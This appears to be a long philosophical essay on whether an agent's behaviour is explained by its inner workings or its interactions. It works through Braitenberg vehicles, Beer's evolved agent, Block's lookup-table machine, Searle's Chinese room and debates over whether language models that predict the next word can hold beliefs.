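| Vehicle | Wires | Effect of light | Left wheel (cm/s) | Right wheel (cm/s) | Turn | Braitenberg's description |
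|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Uncrossed | Speeds the motor up | 8 | 4 | Away from lamp | Coward |
| 2b | Crossed | Speeds the motor up | 4 | 8 | Towards lamp | Aggressive |
| 3a | Uncrossed | Slows the motor down | 2 | 6 | Towards lamp | Loves the lamp |
| 3b | Crossed | Slows the motor down | 6 | 2 | Away from lamp | Explorer |

Course notes from the University of Sussex quote Braitenberg's descriptions of these characters. Vehicle 2b hits lamps at high speed, "as if it wanted to destroy them". Vehicle 3a stays close to its lamp in "quiet admiration". At the moment shown in the table, both are turning towards the lamp at the same rate. The difference between aggression and love appears only as they get closer. When both sensors read 0.95, Vehicle 2b is moving at 9.5 centimetres per second and Vehicle 3a has slowed to 0.5.

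During the approach, the wiring stays the same, but the sensor readings change because the vehicle moves. If Vehicle 2b swings too far left, the lamp is now on its right, so the right sensor reads more, the left wheel speeds up and the vehicle swings back. It homes in on the lamp without any part that stores where the lamp is. In a dark room, Vehicles 2a and 2b both stand still, and in perfectly even light both drive straight ahead. Since they behave alike in each room, an observer there would have no reason to call one a coward and the other aggressive.

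The psychological descriptions predict some behaviour correctly. If we move the lamp, Vehicle 2b follows it, as an attacker would. But they fail in some cases where we can predict the behaviour from the wiring. When the lamp is directly in front of Vehicle 2a, both sensors read the same and both wheels turn at the same speed, so the vehicle we called a coward drives into the lamp. If we place identical lamps at equal distances to the left and right of Vehicle 2b, it drives between them, although an attacker would presumably choose one. On Dennett's view, we can say that Vehicle 2b wants to reach the lamp, as long as we remember that this means very little, as with the thermostat.

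Even when a vehicle's wiring is known, its behaviour can be hard to work out. UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* describes a later book, co-written by the philosopher Jeff Yoshimi, that takes 250 pages to work out the spirals and other paths these vehicles can follow. The paths are harder to calculate when a motor speeds up with more light up to a certain point, then slows down as the light gets stronger. Such a vehicle might approach a lamp, turn away when the light becomes too strong, circle back and do it again. According to the Sussex notes, the only way to find out what some of these vehicles will do is to run them.

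### Guessing the wiring from outside

Someone who has built a vehicle can watch everything it does, including things they never planned. Braitenberg thought it much harder to start from the behaviour and guess the structure, because many mechanisms produce identical behaviour (quoted in Swarthmore's *Lab 4*, 2007). The same reason applied to the lamp-watching device.

The builder has to find only one mechanism that works, and much of the behaviour then comes from the surroundings. The observer sees the combined result and has to work out what each contributed. A robot with a camera, a map and a stored instruction to reach the lamp could follow the same curve as Vehicle 2b. Braitenberg thought that people tend to choose the more elaborate mechanism, and wrote that we overestimate a machine's complexity when we analyse it from outside.

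The first of these points is a matter of logic, but the second is a prediction about people. Cognitive science students at Swarthmore were asked to test it with three simulated robots, all running a variant of Vehicle 2b that also backed away when stuck. Two of the robots had light bulbs on their backs. Each student had to show the robots to three people for at least five minutes and note whether they said the robots wanted or liked things, or imagined more machinery than there was. It's a good test because the robots with bulbs attract the others, although nothing in their program refers to other robots. An observer who says that one robot follows another for company is right that it follows, but it does so because it is drawn to the light.

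Watching the vehicle in more varied circumstances would help. Cover Vehicle 2b's left sensor while the lamp is on the left, and its readings become 0 and 0.4. The crossed wires now send 0.4 to the left wheel and nothing to the right one, so the vehicle turns away from the lamp, whereas a robot steering by a map of the room might not. But anyone with the wiring diagram could predict the vehicle's turn without running the experiment. For these vehicles, the evidential claim, that we have to watch an agent in varied situations, therefore holds at most for people who can't inspect the wiring.

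### An agent that catches circles

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) studies an agent whose behaviour can't be worked out with pencil and paper. The agent exists only in simulation, so Randall Beer, who wrote the paper, knew every equation that governs it. It moves left and right while objects fall towards it from above, and its task is to end up underneath circles and far away from diamonds. The circles are 30 units across, and the diamonds have sides of 30 units, which makes them about 42 units wide from corner to corner.

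The agent's eye consists of seven rays spread over 30 degrees. Each ray drives a sensory neuron, and the closer the object is along that ray, the stronger the input. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which all connect to one another and feed two motor neurons that push the body in opposite directions. Beer set the connection strengths with a genetic algorithm, a search that makes random changes to candidates and keeps those that score best. He scored each candidate on its final distance from the object. After 80 generations, the best agent averaged 99.83% on the 24 drops used to score it and 97.08% on 10,000 drops from random positions. These percentages are average scores based on final distance, not the share of objects the agent sorted correctly.

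The agent first moves to centre the object in its view and then scans from side to side. If the object is a circle, the swings shrink until the agent stops underneath, but if it is a diamond, the agent makes a large movement away. With only seven rays, a circle and a diamond look nearly alike early in the fall, and Beer thinks the scanning probably magnifies the small differences. He tested ellipses, wedges and other shapes and found that the agent responds mainly to width, with the boundary between catching and avoiding at about 33 units.

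One way to study the network by itself is to hold the object still and record the agent's response. When the object is 75 units away, the agent centres a circle and avoids a diamond, but at 50 units it does the opposite. This reversal never matters in a normal fall, because by the time the object is that close, the agent is already under the circle or away from the diamond. Yet nobody could tell from the responses to stationary objects alone that the agent catches circles. Some critics of interpretability research make a similar complaint about studying language models apart from their use.

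Beer also calculated the agent's speed once the network had settled, for an object held at each point in view. In a region in front of the agent, that speed is zero for both circles and diamonds. Some objects enter the region and the agent stops beneath them, but others leave before the neurons have caught up with the change in input. The outcome depends on the state of the neurons when the object arrives and on how it moves through the region. The sorting depends on this delay, and performance dropped sharply when Beer made the interneurons respond faster. An analysis of where the network settles leaves out the delay, because in a real fall the network is still reacting to one view of the object when the next one arrives.

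Beer therefore treated the network, the body and the falling object as one dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities with a rule for how they change together over time. This system has sixteen quantities: the states of the fourteen neurons, the object's height and its horizontal distance from the agent. The neurons move the body, the movement changes the view, and the view changes the neurons. Because nobody can picture sixteen dimensions, Beer plotted three, the object's two coordinates and the output of one interneuron. The 24 drops formed two bundles of curves, one for objects starting on each side, which wound around each other. For circles, the bundles crossed three times and then merged on the centre line, which meant that the agent caught the object. As Beer widened the object, the bundles unwound and no longer met at the end.

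The plots explained the agent's odd habit of catching some shapes that were almost diamonds. At that width, the bundles merged at their third crossing instead of the fourth. Two earlier crossings remained, so Beer predicted that the agent would also catch diamonds in two further ranges of width. He found both, one from about 48 to 54 units and another starting at about 59. The agent had never encountered diamonds that wide during its evolution. Someone who had watched it avoid ordinary diamonds and concluded that it wanted to keep away from them would have predicted that it would avoid these too.

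Beer thinks the behaviour belongs to the whole system and can't be attributed to any one part. He adds that the network doesn't really "know" the difference between circles and diamonds. As with the product formula for the probability of a history, we can't derive any behaviour until we specify what the agent will encounter. Yet Beer gives the network a special role in his own explanation. He worked out that a catch depends on one interneuron silencing another during the last scan, and correctly predicted that the agent would avoid circles if he cut that connection at the right moment. The genetic algorithm had also adjusted only the network, while the body and the falling objects stayed the same.

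Beer found no circle detector, no corner detector and no combination of interneuron activity that stood for width. The same interneurons are active at several points in both kinds of trial. A representationalist should conclude that the agent has no belief that the object is a circle. But this result comes from one agent on one task, and Beer accepts that the task may demand little representation, since the object is always in view.

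The philosopher Andy Clark argues this point in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* (2004), a commentary on Beer's work. He imagines a child playing the same game on a screen. The child may move the wrong way, know at once that it's a mistake and be unable to stop in time. To explain that, we need to separate what the child judged from what her hand did. A method that treats neurons, body and object as quantities of the same kind may hide the difference. Clark suspects we would find inner states that code for the shapes in agents that do know circles from diamonds.

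Clark makes a related objection to Beer's account of when the agent decides. Beer swapped circles and diamonds for each other in mid-fall and found that the agent's commitment to catching or avoiding the object came and went until very late. He concluded that the agent made no stable decision until its movement was nearly complete. Clark replies that this treats decisions as irreversible, whereas people make firm decisions and later change their minds. Beer's test seems fair for an agent whose judgement consists only of its movements, but it would be a poor test for a person.

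### Is interaction more powerful than algorithms?

In 1997 the computer scientist Peter Wegner drew a far more radical conclusion from cases like these, arguing that interaction is more powerful than algorithms. He used "algorithm" to mean what a Turing machine does. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it starts with its whole input written on a tape and takes in nothing else until it finishes. Driving home can't work that way, because the driver has to respond to traffic that isn't known in advance. Wegner proposed "interaction machines", which receive input while they run, and argued that no Turing machine could match them because the outside world can always add to any finite tape. He used Simon's ant as an example. No algorithm can describe all possible beaches, so in his view none can describe how ants behave on them.

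In another of his examples, a person who knows nothing about chess plays two masters at once, with white on one board and black on the other. The player copies each master's moves onto the other board. This procedure involves no reasoning about chess, but the player will score half the points and play like a master throughout.

The weak point is the definition of an algorithm. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper* objects that theorists have long studied algorithms that take input as they run, for instance from a list whose next entry is created only when the program asks for it. Vehicle 2b reads two sensors, swaps the readings, sends them to the motors and repeats. This is an ordinary algorithm that receives input over time. If we write the pairs of readings from a thousand rounds on a tape, a Turing machine can compute the same thousand pairs of wheel speeds. Neither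 the Turing machine nor the vehicle's program could have supplied the readings. Likewise, an ant can follow a rule for going round pebbles on a beach that nobody has described.

The Edinburgh notes add that whether something counts as an interaction machine depends on what we model. A model that includes both chess masters is one large computation with no outside input. Leaving them out gives us an interaction machine, though the person copying the moves does exactly the same thing in both cases. *Why Church's thesis still holds* (Prasse and Rittgen, 1998) likewise points out that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one. Copying chess moves is far from a real challenge to the classical view. According to *Are there new models of computation* (Cockshott and Michaelson, 2007), such a challenge would need a machine that someone could physically build and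 that solved, for example, a problem no Turing machine can solve.

Wegner was right that a program's text doesn't tell us what the program will do in the world. To explain the copying player's twentieth move, we should mention the master who thought of it, and this strongly supports the explanatory claim. But the explanation also needs the copying rule, since a player who ignored the other board would lose both games. Explanations of the robots' behaviour likewise need the wiring. If we swap two wires, the vehicle that rammed the lamp turns away from it, even though the lamp hasn't moved.

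### Being connected to a mind and being part of one

Philosophers disagree about whether surroundings that explain so much of an agent's behaviour count as part of its mind. Clark holds that a mind can extend beyond the body, for example into a notebook that its owner relies on as other people rely on memory. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that being coupled to a mathematician does not make a pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4.

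Adams and Aizawa call it the coupling-constitution fallacy to conclude that a thing is part of an agent's thinking because it interacts closely with the agent. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle, but they aren't part of it. Adams and Aizawa say that whether a thing is part of thinking depends on the kind of process going on in it. They propose that cognition must involve content that, unlike the meaning of a stop sign, doesn't derive from a convention, and that, on the evidence, such processes occur in brains and not in tools. They concede that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so their objection to the inference is better supported than their own proposal.

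In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that the two sides have largely misunderstood each other and that the objection doesn't defeat the extended mind. He had counted a coupled resource as part of the mind only if it was reliably available and the person could easily get at its information and trusted it more or less automatically. Adams and Aizawa say that a rock you always carried and trusted would then count as part of your memory. This seems unfair, because a plain rock has no information to retrieve. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. They think cognition spreads across a coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its activity means.

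Beer's falling circle fails all of these tests. It is a new object on each trial, the agent doesn't consult it for stored information, and nothing in the system takes responsibility for a mistake. So supporters of the extended mind have no more reason than its critics to count the circle as part of the agent's mind. Beer's results don't require them to, because they show only that the agent's behaviour depends on the circle, as a muscle's contraction depends on a nerve.

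The objection also does not refute the constitutive claim, which is only that an agent's actions, beliefs and goals depend partly on its interactions. The device that called a nurse depended on nurses coming, but nobody would count the nurses as part of the device. Similarly, Beer's agent counts as catching a circle only if there is a circle to catch. This agent gives less support to the claim about beliefs, because Beer found no inner state that represents the circle and whose content could depend on the agent's surroundings.

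## The lookup-table machine: the same conversation from different workings

Much of what the simple robots did came from their surroundings, but the strongest case for explaining an agent by its algorithm is a machine described in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It would converse like an intelligent person whatever anyone typed to it, but its method is so crude that Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, we could know what an agent would say in every possible exchange and still not know whether it thinks.

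### Aunt Bertha's replies

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block thought the test depended too much on the judge. ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", was convincing enough that its author's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. So Block considers a better definition, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By intelligence he means thought or reason, not cleverness. He says "capacity" because people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid can still think.

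His machine has this capacity. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type within an hour and in which the second party always makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A smaller version stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. For an hour, such a machine could have the same policy as Aunt Bertha but run a different algorithm, as with the two versions of the lamp-watching device.

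Block's argument then runs as follows:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything a judge types, as an intelligent speaker can.
2. The machine is not intelligent.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.
4. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Block argues that if the machine makes a clever pun, the wit belongs to the programmer who thought of it as a reply to that very conversation, because the machine only found it on the list. He thinks a machine that learned, or solved problems by general methods, would be using its own intelligence even though people built it. He also doesn't require a machine to work as we do. He would call Martians intelligent if they wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, even if their psychology turned out to be very different from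 ours. He rules out one kind of process but doesn't say what all intelligent processes have in common.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) rejects the second premise. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing a calculation with its stored result. If cognitive science one day produced a program that models a human mind, they could in principle automate such changes until only a table was left, and no one would have had to think up Aunt Bertha's replies. McDermott argues that if we credited the original program with mental states, we should also credit the table with them, because it is a faster but shorter-lived version of the same program. This is a good reason not to base the case against the table on the programmers' intelligence. But the stored results may also be a record of thinking that no longer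 takes place. Someone who looks up 347 × 702 in a book of products gets the right answer without multiplying, even if the book was printed by a machine that could multiply.

The step from 3 to 4 also needs defending, because the table and the aunt differ in their histories as well as in their workings. Block replies that a table formed by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, since its processing would be just as elementary. He also uses Wegner's example of a player who copies moves between two chess masters to show that a brilliant performance may only reflect someone else's intelligence. Yet we expose the copier by discovering that his moves come from the other board, whereas we have to open the machine to discover that it uses a table.

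### How big the table would be

With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴³ possible strings of 100 characters, about the length of a short sentence. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if every atom could store a whole string, we would need about 10⁶³ universes to store them all.

Most of these strings are gibberish, and the smaller version of the machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might type. If the judge types half of the 100 characters, the machine must store about 27⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁷² replies, which is fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a conversation twice as long brings the number back to 10¹⁴³. Block roughly estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for an hour. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, and estimates that there are more than 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at every turn. After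 fifty turns, the number of entries has more than 17,000 digits.

Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, turned the question round and calculated how long a conversation the largest possible table could sustain. He was generous to the table. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit of information, so speech at 200 words a minute carries about 16.7 bits a second. A table with room for N bits therefore lasts at most

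t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber assumed a store the size of the universe that holds one bit in every cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres. This gives N ≈ 10¹⁸⁴ bits, enough for a table that covers 37 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times wider, the table would cover another 0.6 seconds. Replies from a store as large as the universe would take billions of years to arrive. A store small enough to reply in time, given the speed of light, could cover at most 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would cover less than six seconds.

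### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block thinks not, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a definition has to give the right answer in possible cases as well as actual ones. The limits on the table come from physics, such as how finely matter divides and how fast signals travel, and he sees no reason why a change in the laws of physics should turn a search through a list into thought. His argument works against a definition, but not against the more modest view that, in our universe, anything that passes a long Turing test is in fact intelligent. According to McDermott, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot think Turing claimed no more than that.

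Dennett raised a different objection at a conference in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each added step of a task multiplies the resources required. This condition excludes the lookup table and keeps the rest of the definition.

Block answers that Dennett has conceded the main point, because a limit on search is a condition on what happens inside the machine. This seems right, and it is a problem for interpretationism. In an hour-long conversation, we could predict the table's replies by treating it as a rational agent, just as well as we could predict Aunt Bertha's, so both would be believers by Dennett's own test. If the table still isn't intelligent, that must be because of how it works inside.

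Block's other answers are weaker. He says Dennett's condition is ambiguous, because a cleverly compressed table might pass if a machine only has to delay the explosion long enough, while human brains might fail if it has to avoid the explosion altogether. He also calls the condition ad hoc, and imagines a computer that copies a person's behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in their body. This computer needs no exploding search, yet Block suggests that it isn't thinking. That suggestion would count against almost any computer model of a mind, and Block told Shieber in 2002 that the passage went too far.

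In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that a table is possible in principle and that intelligence requires something better, but he argues that conversation alone can show that a machine has it. Suppose a judge picks 100 questions at random from all possible questions, and the machine answers more than 75 of them sensibly. By Shieber's calculation, a machine that can handle fewer than half of all questions has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of doing this. With 1,000 questions, the chance falls to about 1 in 10²⁷. The machine must therefore have a general capacity to answer questions, and that capacity can't come from a table after the first minute, because the table would be too large to exist. Shieber concludes that Block's argument gives us no practical reason to doubt that such a machine is intelligent, though he doesn't claim to have proved that it is.

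His reasoning rules out a complete table, but not every combination of stored conversations and other techniques. Block thought that a smaller set of stored conversations, plus tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people, who also get bored and lose track of the conversation. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how such tricks could make a real difference to a table of this size, and that anyone who managed it would probably have solved hard problems in AI in the process.

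### Searle's room

A year before Block's paper, John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) drew a more sweeping conclusion from a similar example. Searle disputed some researchers' claim that programs like Roger Schank's, which answered questions about stories, literally understood those stories. In one story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate it, such a program could answer no, although the story doesn't mention it.

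Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to those he receives, and he recognises them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program would do, without understanding any of the Chinese.

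Searle's conclusion is much stronger than Block's, though people often treat their two examples as the same. Block objects to one very simple algorithm and allows that a better one could produce intelligence. He thinks that some systems run by a person shuffling symbols would be intelligent, while others would not be, because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among ours. Searle says that no program is enough for understanding, because a person could follow any program without understanding anything. He thinks understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, or of something else with equivalent powers. In terms of Marr's levels, Block thinks intelligence depends on the algorithm and Searle thinks understanding depends on the hardware, so someone who wants to explain an agent by its algorithm can use Block's argument but not Searle's.

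The *systems reply* is that Searle is only part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a system inside a person may have abilities the person can't draw on. Suppose the rulebook encoded a strong chess program in unfamiliar symbols. Searle could memorise it and beat most opponents without knowing he was playing chess. He would no doubt say that this isn't understanding chess, but he would need a reason other than not knowing what the symbols mean.

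The *robot reply* appeals to interaction. If we put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbols would be connected to the hamburgers it saw and picked up. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that running a program isn't sufficient for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Again, this shows only that the man inside learns nothing. According to the reply, the robot's states would be about hamburgers because of what causes them and what they cause, much as Dennett thought a thermostat's state is about the boiler it is attached to, even though nothing inside the thermostat knows about the boiler.

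### What a test of a language model can't settle

Alex Grzankowski's *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (2024) applies Block's lesson to language models. It criticises a 2023 paper in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by the psychology of intelligence and concluded from its answers that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence.

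Grzankowski's first objection is that these tests rely on background knowledge that we lack about language models. When a crow bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle, we take it to be solving a problem partly because we know from evolution and anatomy that its brain resembles ours in relevant ways. A language model runs on silicon and has trained on an enormous amount of text, so the same performance is weaker evidence of the same kind of process. His second objection is that a system may mimic intelligent behaviour without being intelligent, as Block's table does. He sets aside the table's size because such a table is at least logically possible. That possibility shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, but Shieber's calculation still bears on whether they are good evidence of it.

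Behavioural tests can sometimes expose a mimic. Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof. When investigators put blinders on him and changed the questioner, they found that he did well only when the questioner knew the answer. He was reading people's unintended cues. Grzankowski accepts that more observation solved this case. But the investigators had to think of the rival explanation before they could test it, and with a language model we may not know which rival explanations to consider.

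Grzankowski proposes looking at the process itself instead. One of his examples is a study by Wang and colleagues (2022) of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence that says John and Mary went shopping and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model can complete it with "Mary". The researchers traced the parts of the network responsible and found that, roughly, they find the names so far, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Grzankowski says this is closer to mechanical pattern matching than to competence with language, because it doesn't use who is giving or the fact that people rarely give things to themselves.

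The discovery also suggests a new test. Suppose the text reads "John and Mary went to the shops. Mary bought bread. John gave a bottle of milk to". Both names now occur twice, so a program that used only this rule would discard both, while an English speaker would still say "Mary". Someone who had seen only sentences of the first kind might never think to try the second.

Grzankowski leaves open the possibility that language models can think. He borrows a theory from Fred Dretske, on which an inner state represents something if it reliably indicates that thing and the system has come to use it for that reason. For example, an animal might have a brain state that occurs when fruit hangs overhead. If reaching up in that state repeatedly gets it fruit, the link between the state and the movement grows stronger, and the state comes to mean that fruit is there. Training might give a network's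 inner states meaning in the same way. Grzankowski finds a more promising case in a network that was trained on the board game Othello and seems to keep track of the board.

He also explains why the difference would matter in practice. Two models could produce the same list of rejected mortgage applicants, with every Hispanic American applicant on it. One responds to some irrelevant property that happens to match ethnicity perfectly among the applicants, while the other represents their ethnicity and uses it. A bank should shut both down, but only the second is carrying out a racist policy.

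### Memorised answers

Shieber's limit rules out a lookup table for open-ended conversation, but not for an exam. The answers to a thousand published questions would fit in a small file, and a language model's training text may have included both the questions and the answers. A model could therefore score highly on such an exam through a process much like Block's. Bubeck and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by asking GPT-4 to combine ideas in new ways. Testers can also change the details of a question or use questions written after the model's training ended.

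In 2025, Ku and colleagues discussed a letter-counting result in which GPT-4 did far better when the answer was 30 than when it was 29. A program that counted letters one by one would do about equally well on both, so the gap is a warning sign that GPT-4 may not have been simply counting. GPT-4 need not have stored the answer to any particular list, but its success depended on how common the answer was in written text. The outputs alone were enough to reveal this, so careful testing is still useful even if Grzankowski is right that we should look inside. But the outputs don't show how GPT-4 reached its correct answers, since it may have counted the letters in some lists and guessed a common number for others. To separate those cases, researchers would have to trace how it reached each answer.

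New problems give stronger evidence. If a model correctly proves a theorem that nobody has proved before, it can't have copied the proof from its training text. That rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, but it leaves open what process produced the proof and whether we should describe that process in terms of beliefs and goals.

### What is left for interactions

Suppose a judge asks both Aunt Bertha and the machine to name their favourite philosopher, and both answer "Heraclitus". To explain either answer, we have to cite the question, and perhaps an earlier remark about rivers. So the lookup table is not a counterexample to the explanatory claim, at least for conversation. But the judge typed the same things to both, so the exchange can't explain why only Aunt Bertha was giving an opinion. If Block is right, we can't explain that difference by citing interactions instead of the algorithm.

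Block also refutes any version of the constitutive claim on which an agent's actual and possible exchanges completely determine its beliefs. But the claim is only that beliefs depend partly on interactions. Testing that would require keeping the workings the same and changing the surroundings, whereas Block keeps the conversation the same and changes the workings. On Dretske's theory, the surroundings matter because what a state represents depends on what it indicated while the system was learning to use it. Someone can therefore accept both Block's argument and the constitutive claim.

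Block's example shows that watching an agent interact may not be enough to find out what it believes, but not that watching is useless. The ease of inspecting this machine is a more serious threat to the evidential claim that such watching is necessary. An engineer could open the machine before anyone had typed a word to it, see that it only searched a list and conclude, with Block, that it had no opinion about Heraclitus. The engineer could also read on the tape every reply it would ever give, far more than any judge could learn in an hour.

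## The chatbot: does "it only predicts the next word" settle what it thinks?

Nobody could build Block's lookup table, but chatbots exist, and many people think they produce their answers just as mindlessly. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many r's are in "strawberry", a question that earlier models often got wrong. The chatbot answers two. The user types "Are you sure?", and the chatbot apologises and gives the correct answer, three.

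The natural description is that the chatbot believed there were two, thought again and changed its mind because it wanted to get the answer right. The best-known objection is that it can't have done any of this, because it only predicts the next word.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It may receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates each token's list using the lists for earlier tokens, so the numbers for "bat" can reflect whether the text has mentioned cricket or caves. From the last token's final list, the model calculates the probabilities for the next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to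 the text and repeats the process. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how training makes the results useful. Developers first adjust the model's weights, the stored numbers that control these calculations, until it predicts existing text well. Then people or other AI systems rate its responses, and the developers adjust the weights so that it gives more responses like the highly rated ones.

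When the user types "Are you sure?", the software runs the model again, with the same weights, on a text that now includes the wrong answer and the challenge. The longer text makes "three" a more probable continuation than "two". We therefore have to cite the user's challenge to explain the correction, as the explanatory claim requires.

The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that nobody has a belief unless they can revise it when faced with strong evidence against it. A model whose weights never change might seem unable to revise anything, and so unable to believe anything. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn within a conversation, citing a 2021 study by Xie and colleagues in which GPT-2 learned from examples in its prompt much as an ideal statistician would. The network's internal activity can change with the evidence in the text even though its weights stay fixed.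 The model loses what it learned this way when the conversation ends, but people also forget things they have learned.

### The "Just an X" fallacy

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge has called an LLM "just a statistical algorithm" that doesn't think, and the psychologist Gary Marcus has described such systems as basically autocomplete. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) quotes both as examples of an attitude known as "justaism". The argument is that we can explain everything a chatbot outputs as next-word prediction, without mentioning beliefs or goals, so we have no reason to think the chatbot has any.

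Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this inference the "Just an X" fallacy. They start from what anyone can observe, such as ChatGPT answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from the details of its computations or a theory of mind. They then argue that answering a question implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full-blown agent with beliefs, desires and intentions, though they leave consciousness aside.

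Cappelen and Dever are right about the fallacy, because a thing that works by simple steps may also do something complicated. Their positive argument is less secure. Block's table also answers questions in the everyday sense, so either the table knows things or we need to learn more about a chatbot before we say that it answers in the sense that implies knowledge. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, treats as open whether chatbots really converse or only produce text mechanically, like a parrot or a printer. The chatbot's first answer, that "strawberry" contains two r's, is also awkward for Cappelen and Dever, because it is false and nobody can know something false. They reply that people make mistakes too. That is fair, and a person who gives a wrong answer usually believes it, but then answering has to imply belief directly, without going through knowledge.

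Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that the next-word argument must meet two conditions to show that beliefs are superfluous. The explanation without beliefs must compete with the one that cites them, so that we can't accept both, and it must be the better explanation.

The explanations don't obviously compete. If someone takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain, we can also explain her movements by the activity of her nerve cells, and few people think this shows she had no belief. Anyone who thinks a chatbot's matrix multiplications rule out beliefs has to say why nerve cells don't. Training to predict words doesn't rule out beliefs either. To predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to complete a logical argument. It may do so by reasoning or by recalling similar sentences, and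 we can't tell which from the fact that it was trained to predict words.

Next-word prediction isn't clearly the better explanation either. It has fewer parts, but it would have explained "two", "three" or "seven" equally well, so nobody could use it to predict what the chatbot would answer. If we instead say that the chatbot now believes there are three, we can predict that it will also write "three" when the user asks for a summary of the conversation, though that prediction may be wrong.

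### When a low-level description does win

Some low-level descriptions do rule out high-level ones. Suppose a toy calculator displays 4 when a child presses 2 + 2. If we learn that it displays 4 whatever the child presses, we know it isn't adding. Learning that it works by switching transistors wouldn't settle the question, because transistors can carry out many procedures, including addition.

"It predicts the next word" is like the remark about transistors. It describes the form of the output and what the developers rewarded, but not how the model arrives at its prediction. Suppose researchers traced the chatbot's calculations and found that it answered "three" only because that number often follows an apology about spelling. That would rule out the claim that it had counted the letters.

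Whether a finding like this would also rule out belief depends on how much the word "belief" implies about mechanism. Shevlin distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which require a particular kind of process, from "shallow" ones, which don't. His example of a deep concept is mental imagery. Around 4% of people report having little or none, yet they do well at tasks such as working out how an object would look from another angle. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. Shevlin counts belief and desire as shallow. Block would presumably disagree about thought, since he denies that a machine thinks if it only looks up its replies. Saying that a chatbot predicts the next word wouldn't settle this disagreement, because Block objects to a particular procedure and that description doesn't identify one.

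The argument from training works better against reports of feelings. If the chatbot says that its mistake embarrassed it, we would expect those words whether or not it felt anything, because its training text contains many people saying the same. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this explanation plausibly competes with the one that cites a feeling. The same doubt applies to "I believe there are three" as a report of a belief. But we can check a belief about letters in other ways, for instance by asking the chatbot to draw one box for each r.

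A different kind of argument is that a chatbot's training history makes mental states impossible. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues argued that text from language models, which they called "stochastic parrots", can't express an intention to communicate, because training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that human raters reward a model for responses that suit its readers, so the model may well have learned to represent what readers have in mind. This doesn't prove that models have learned to do so, but it puts the burden of proof on those who say it's impossible.

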